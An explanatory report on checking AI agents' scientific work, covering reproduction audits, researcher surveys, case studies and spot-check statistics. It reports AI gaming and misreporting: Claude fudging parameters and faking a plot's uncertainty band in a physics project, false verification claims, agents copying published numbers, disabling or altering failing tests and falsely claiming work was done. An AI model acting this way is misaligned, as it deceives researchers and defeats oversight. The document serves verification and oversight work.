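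With this information, 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks were judged to require nothing from the authors, so a failed run is a poor reason to reject a result. Three of the 48 successful checks did require a clarification or repair, so a successful run doesn't rule out problems. After human review, the conference raised 20 issues in ten papers, such as missing code and differences between code and paper. It eventually closed all 20, some without a full reproduction.

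The auditor can make the kinds of mistake it is looking for. Dong and colleagues mention a reproduction project at another conference whose organisers mixed up units of time in a comparison and had to withdraw their claim that a paper was wrong. They also cite a benchmark in which agents that lacked the necessary files sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper, which is another reason to hide the published results from agents.

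A partial re-run can still be worth a lot if the auditor states which steps it covered. In the controller study, the auditor could choose among these:

| Part re-run | Time | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| The script that builds the table | Seconds | The table follows from `results.csv` |
| The 4,000 episodes, with the saved controllers | About 30 minutes | The saved controllers achieve the reported rates |
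| One training run and its episodes | About 40 minutes | The training code can produce such a controller |
| Everything | Nearly 14 hours | The whole procedure yields the reported result |

The first option is easy to mistake for a real reproduction. The coin-flipping script's rows would pass it, because a script that only reprints saved numbers will always match the paper.

Retraining a sample of the controllers is a good compromise. Suppose the agent never carried out five of the 20 training runs and copied their results from others. If the auditor retrains three runs chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is

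1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18) ≈ 60%

Six runs raise the chance to 87% and take about four hours. The auditor should choose the runs only after the group has finalized its files and published their hashes, so that nobody can prepare those runs in advance.

An auditor may re-run a copied run without recognising it. On the same machine, with the same seed and software, a retrained controller should usually reproduce all 200 outcomes, so a copied run would stand out. On different hardware, small rounding differences can lead to a different controller. If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs, two independent runs typically differ by several points, so a retrained controller that scores 78% instead of 84% wouldn't show that the original run was copied.

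## How much human oversight the work needs

Most researchers who use AI-written code check it by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a survey in July and August 2025. Each respondent described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided the output was acceptable. The team was able to classify 506 of the accounts, each of which could mention several checks.

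| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Asked a different AI tool | 0.4% |

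The most popular check was whether the code runs, and code that fails silently passes it. Of the 88 respondents who had asked for help with debugging, 31 mentioned no other check. Some people did much better. For example, one made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. But another respondent admitted to reading the code less and less as a project grew.

Respondents' self-rated confidence in judging the tool's output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported (a correlation of 0.05). It rose with their trust in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). A researcher who feels confident judging the code may therefore have tested it no more than one who doesn't.

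The accounts include only what people thought worth mentioning, so the 2.8% figure for automated tests is probably too low. In the same group, 28.7% said they regularly write unit tests. About 62% mainly used ChatGPT and only 1.4% mainly used Claude Code, so the survey is weak evidence of how people check an agent that carries out a whole analysis.

### A physicist who checked every step

In Anthropic's *Vibe physics* (March 2026), Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gives an unusually detailed account of supervising such an agent. He guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. When an electron and a positron collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. Physicists can predict how often each value occurs, but their usual approximations fail near one value, called the Sudakov shoulder.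 Claude's task was to correct the prediction there.

Schwartz chose a problem at the level of a second-year graduate student, one with established methods, so that he could check every step himself. He gave Claude only text instructions and never edited a file. The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and about 40 hours of processor time for simulations. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising.

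By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 of 102 planned tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and its plots matched expectations. Schwartz then read it closely and told Claude to compare it with its own notes, which revealed a wrong formula. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Checking further, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying errors.

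A later plot showed the prediction with an uncertainty band that was supposed to combine three sources of uncertainty. Claude had left out one source because it made the band too wide, then altered the curve to make it smoother, so the plot looked just as a physicist would hope.

Some of the verification was also false. When Schwartz asked whether the formulas reduced to known results in a simpler case, Claude wrote that they did, in documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In the code, it had replaced a complicated formula with a product of two factors. The product gave the right limit when one factor was 1, as any such product would.

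Asking Claude to check its work again caught some errors but not all. It tended to stop after finding one, so Schwartz repeated the request until nothing new appeared. Even then, the whole calculation still rested on an incorrect factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had taken part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and kept treating the result as correct. Repeating the question gave it no new information. Under pressure, Claude would also give the answer Schwartz seemed to want, so a newly reported error was weak evidence of a real mistake.

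Schwartz did not spot the error right away either, and he needed hours to confirm it. He then told Claude which part was wrong and asked it to derive that part from first principles, and Claude corrected it. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), presents the factorization theorem as a main result, so the error would have undermined its central claim.

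Specific tests worked much better than general requests. One such test checks that the prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists choose for the calculation. Claude didn't run this test on its own, but once Schwartz named the standard checks, each took about five minutes and exposed faults in the equations or the code. As with CLAX-PT, the expert's main contribution was knowing what to question. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few cases they all missed the same terms.

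He estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, which makes the project roughly six to eleven times faster. This is his own guess, since he didn't do the work without AI, and it appears on the website of the company that makes Claude. The speedup also depends on his expertise, because a less experienced supervisor would have had the same polished draft on day three but been much less likely to find its faults.

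### A fault that surfaced in a talk

In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), cosmologist Paul Sutter describes finding his mistake while presenting a new version of his program VIDE to collaborators that February. VIDE finds voids, the empty regions between galaxies. Over several weeks, coding agents had rewritten its core to run ten times faster. The new version also handled the edges of a survey differently, where a region can look empty only because nobody observed what lies beyond it.

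Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator asked Sutter about the edges, and Sutter answered easily. The collaborator asked again and pointed, and Sutter realized that the method and everything calculated from it were wrong.

Sutter had questioned the agents' reasoning during those weeks, and their answers had stayed consistent. He had felt no doubt, which fits the survey's finding about confidence. He now thinks a couple of hours of checking would have caught the fault, though he doesn't name a specific test. One possible test is to cut a mock survey with ragged edges out of a complete simulated universe and see whether VIDE finds the same voids in both.

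Careful checking can use up the time that the agent saves. In *Claude the scientist(?)*, the neuroscientist Mike Cohen describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to study typing errors in 236 million keystrokes. He ran all the code himself. One early result was that people held keys for about 85 milliseconds less, on average, before a mistake. When he looked at the full distribution, the median had barely moved. A minority of events, caused by keyboard mechanics, had shifted the mean. A fresh Claude session found some other errors. Cohen isn't sure that using AI made the project any faster.

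His estimate is as informal as Schwartz's, and the two are compatible. Supervision saves time only if it takes less time than doing the work, and Cohen's analysis was probably easier to do by hand than a calculation that would have taken months.

### The dispute over human review

Software developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Some see human review as the bottleneck that prevents AI from speeding up development. Others believe people must remain accountable and take part in every review.

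The argument for human oversight at every stage is that the faults are hard to see. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a talk by Nihar Shah, whose team had tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four research pitfalls. He said that finding the misconduct took a lot of sleuthing, and warned that human authors could publish work with such problems without knowing it. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, replied that these systems already carry disclaimers that human oversight is essential at every stage, but a disclaimer does little when a researcher is in a hurry to publish.

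Programmer George Hotz argues that the problem will get worse because better models produce flaws that are harder to detect (The Decoder, *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*). One of his examples is a model that disables a failing test and then reports that all tests passed.

StrongDM's AI team already works by the rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to Simon Willison's *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The team writes specifications and test scenarios, and agents revise the code until it satisfies them. Willison asks how this could be sensible when language models make such inhuman mistakes. An OpenAI developer known as roon, quoted in The Decoder, expects hand review to end soon. He accepts that some bugs will be hard to find and may bring down entire systems, but thinks they will eventually get fixed.

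This argument is weaker for research code. Users complain when an online service breaks, but a paper's readers have no other source for its results, so nobody complains that a published success rate of 90% should have been 82%. The specifications also have to come from someone who knows what the right answer would look like, which was the part of the work that Schwartz could not delegate.

But supporters of automation are right that human review is scarce and fallible. In *MLR-Bench*, model judges that could read the code caught more than the human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The company kept up by letting more work skip human review. The share of proposed code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Changes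 written with AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after allowing for their size.

Other evidence supports this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers who used AI reviewers did not find it easier to keep up.

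These figures come from ordinary software, and none of them measures how many faults got through. Barnes sees the same shift in science. He estimates that an agent can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, and that validating them then takes days or weeks. Many research groups won't have that much time for every script, so they need to decide where a person's attention matters most.

### Whether better models need less checking

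The amount of oversight needed can depend heavily on the model. In *Into the Unknown*, integrity results differed widely between agents, even between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A group therefore can't use Schwartz's experience with the older Opus 4.5 to determine how much supervision its current model needs.

Recent models still make unsupported claims that look like evidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about how the study was built, all in the same confident tone. The researcher noticed the unsupported claims only after challenging inconsistencies in the model's description. Tracing the numbers back to the result files would not have exposed these claims, because the numbers were correct.

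*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) looked for models that claimed to have run a calculation when they had not. A search of responses from eight model configurations flagged 26 passages, and two experts confirmed ten as false claims. The search relied on particular wording, so it may have missed other false claims, and the count doesn't establish how often they occur.

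A group can test its own model instead of relying on such reports. It can give the model several tasks with known answers, count the faults that reach the final result, and repeat the test whenever it changes models. If, over many tasks, the automatic checks catch everything an expert catches, the expert can review less of the routine work.

### How many claims to check

Spot checks are a cheap way to find out whether a paper has widespread problems. If a share r of its claims is wrong, a randomly chosen claim is correct with probability 1 − r. The probability that m random checks find at least one wrong claim is

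P = 1 − (1 − r)^m

FABSCORE flagged 21.2% of the claims it examined. At that rate, 12 checks find a wrong claim with a probability of 94%, and 13 checks raise this to 95.5%. Rarer errors take far more work:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 21.2% | 13 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula slightly overstates how many checks a short paper needs, because nobody checks the same claim twice. If exactly five of 100 claims are wrong, 45 checks are enough instead of 59.

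When m checks find nothing, the same formula gives an upper limit for r. Setting (1 − r)^m to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately

r ≤ 3/m

with 95% confidence. After 30 clean checks, up to about 10% of the claims could still be wrong. After 13, the limit is about 23%, or 21% without the approximation. Thirteen clean checks therefore don't justify calling a paper sound.

Both formulas assume that a check always detects a wrong claim. If it detects only half of them, the 21.2% in the first formula becomes 10.6%, and the group needs 27 checks. Comparing a number with a table is a weak check, and a stronger one involves tracing the number to its run, reading the code that computed it and recalculating it where possible.

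Errors also tend to cluster, because one faulty script can spoil a whole table. Suppose a paper has ten tables of ten numbers, and every number in two of the tables is wrong. Thirteen numbers drawn at random from the whole paper will include a wrong one about 96% of the time. But an auditor may prefer to check 13 numbers from just two tables, because each new table means opening more files. The chance of picking at least one bad table is then only 38%. If the auditor finds no errors, the 13 numbers amount to only two checks, and the 3/m limit is no longer useful.

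Clustering between papers causes a different problem, because the average error rate may describe few papers. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong in half of all papers and 40.4% are wrong in the other half, for an average of 21.2%. Thirteen checks per paper will find an error in almost every paper in the worse half but in only 23% of those in the better half. The overall chance of finding an error is therefore about 61%, compared with 95% if every paper had the average rate.

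Random checks also ignore importance. In a paper with 100 claims, 13 checks have only a 13% chance of including the main result. The group should therefore check every headline claim and the steps it depends on, then sample from the rest:

1. List all the numerical claims and mark the headline ones.
2. Freeze the files before drawing the sample.
3. Check every headline claim back to the data.
4. Draw the sample from the remaining claims with a random-number generator that the agent does not control.
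5. If a claim is wrong, find the cause and check everything else that used the same code or file.

Random sampling becomes less useful as models improve, because errors become rarer. If 1% of items contain an error, a reviewer must check 299 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Most groups don't have time for that many checks, and their time is better spent checking the headline claims.

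### Matching the oversight to the use

How much a person should check depends on what happens if the result is wrong. The scheme below is a proposal based on the evidence for the individual checks, and no study has tested it as a whole. Each level in the table includes the checks from the levels above it.

| Use of the result | What runs automatically | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory plot | Tripwires, static checks and a provenance record | Whether the plot makes sense and is worth pursuing |
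| Published result | Reference answers, negative controls, numbers generated from the result files, and an audit by another company's model | Which reference answers and tolerances to use, whether the headline claims and a random sample hold, and whether the conclusion follows |
| Guidance for treatment or policy | A complete re-run in a clean environment and a second implementation | Whether the data suit the decision, how large an error would change it, and whether the evidence is strong enough to act on |

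At the first level, any member of the group can decide, since a misleading plot wastes at most a few days of work. At the second level, the decision requires someone who knows the subject. A tripwire can detect that 400 start conditions have no speed, but only someone familiar with the sensor can say whether it tends to fail in difficult starts. That person also has to approve any change to the checks.

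At the third level, at least one expert should come from outside the project. Suppose a clinic wants to use the new controller in a machine that helps patients stand up, and requires a success rate of 85%. The faulty version of the study reports 90%, but the true rate is 82%, so the missing records would lead the clinic to accept a controller that doesn't meet its requirement. The clinic also needs to know whether the recorded starts resemble those of its patients. Re-running the code can't establish this, so the clinic may need new trials on the real machine.

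The scheme's weak point is that results move between levels. A quick plot can end up in a talk and then in a paper without anyone repeating the checks. To catch this, the provenance record can include a label such as "exploratory", and the script that builds the paper can halt when it finds that label on an input.

Much of this also appears in published rules. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* mostly covers the automatic part. It tells agents to stop at the first unexpected input and bans silent fallbacks. It also recommends asserting facts known from the data's documentation, such as the number of gene sequences. A researcher writes a simple version of the analysis for a small part of the data, checks it carefully and compares the full program with it.

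The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*, a neuroscientist's overview of ten rules for researchers, gives the researcher a larger role. It calls for writing tests before code, warns that assistants may change a test to make it pass, and holds the scientist responsible for every result. Its author once had Claude Code rewrite a brain-imaging tool to run on a graphics processor. Claude said the new version used the processor, but quick testing showed that the processor was idle and the program was slower than the original. It took several hours of debugging to establish that the method could not work on that machine.

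That overview recommends that researchers closely examine any code that produces scientific results. The proposal above is less strict about exploratory plots, and for published results it focuses on reading the code behind the headline claims. Barnes relies even less on people reading code. His PROOF Ladder grades how well a project documents the AI's work, whatever the result is for, and his software assumes that researchers will examine only plots and data files while automated tests cover the code. Schwartz's project is a good reason not to rely on plots for a published result, because his final, correct figure looked much like the one Claude had faked.
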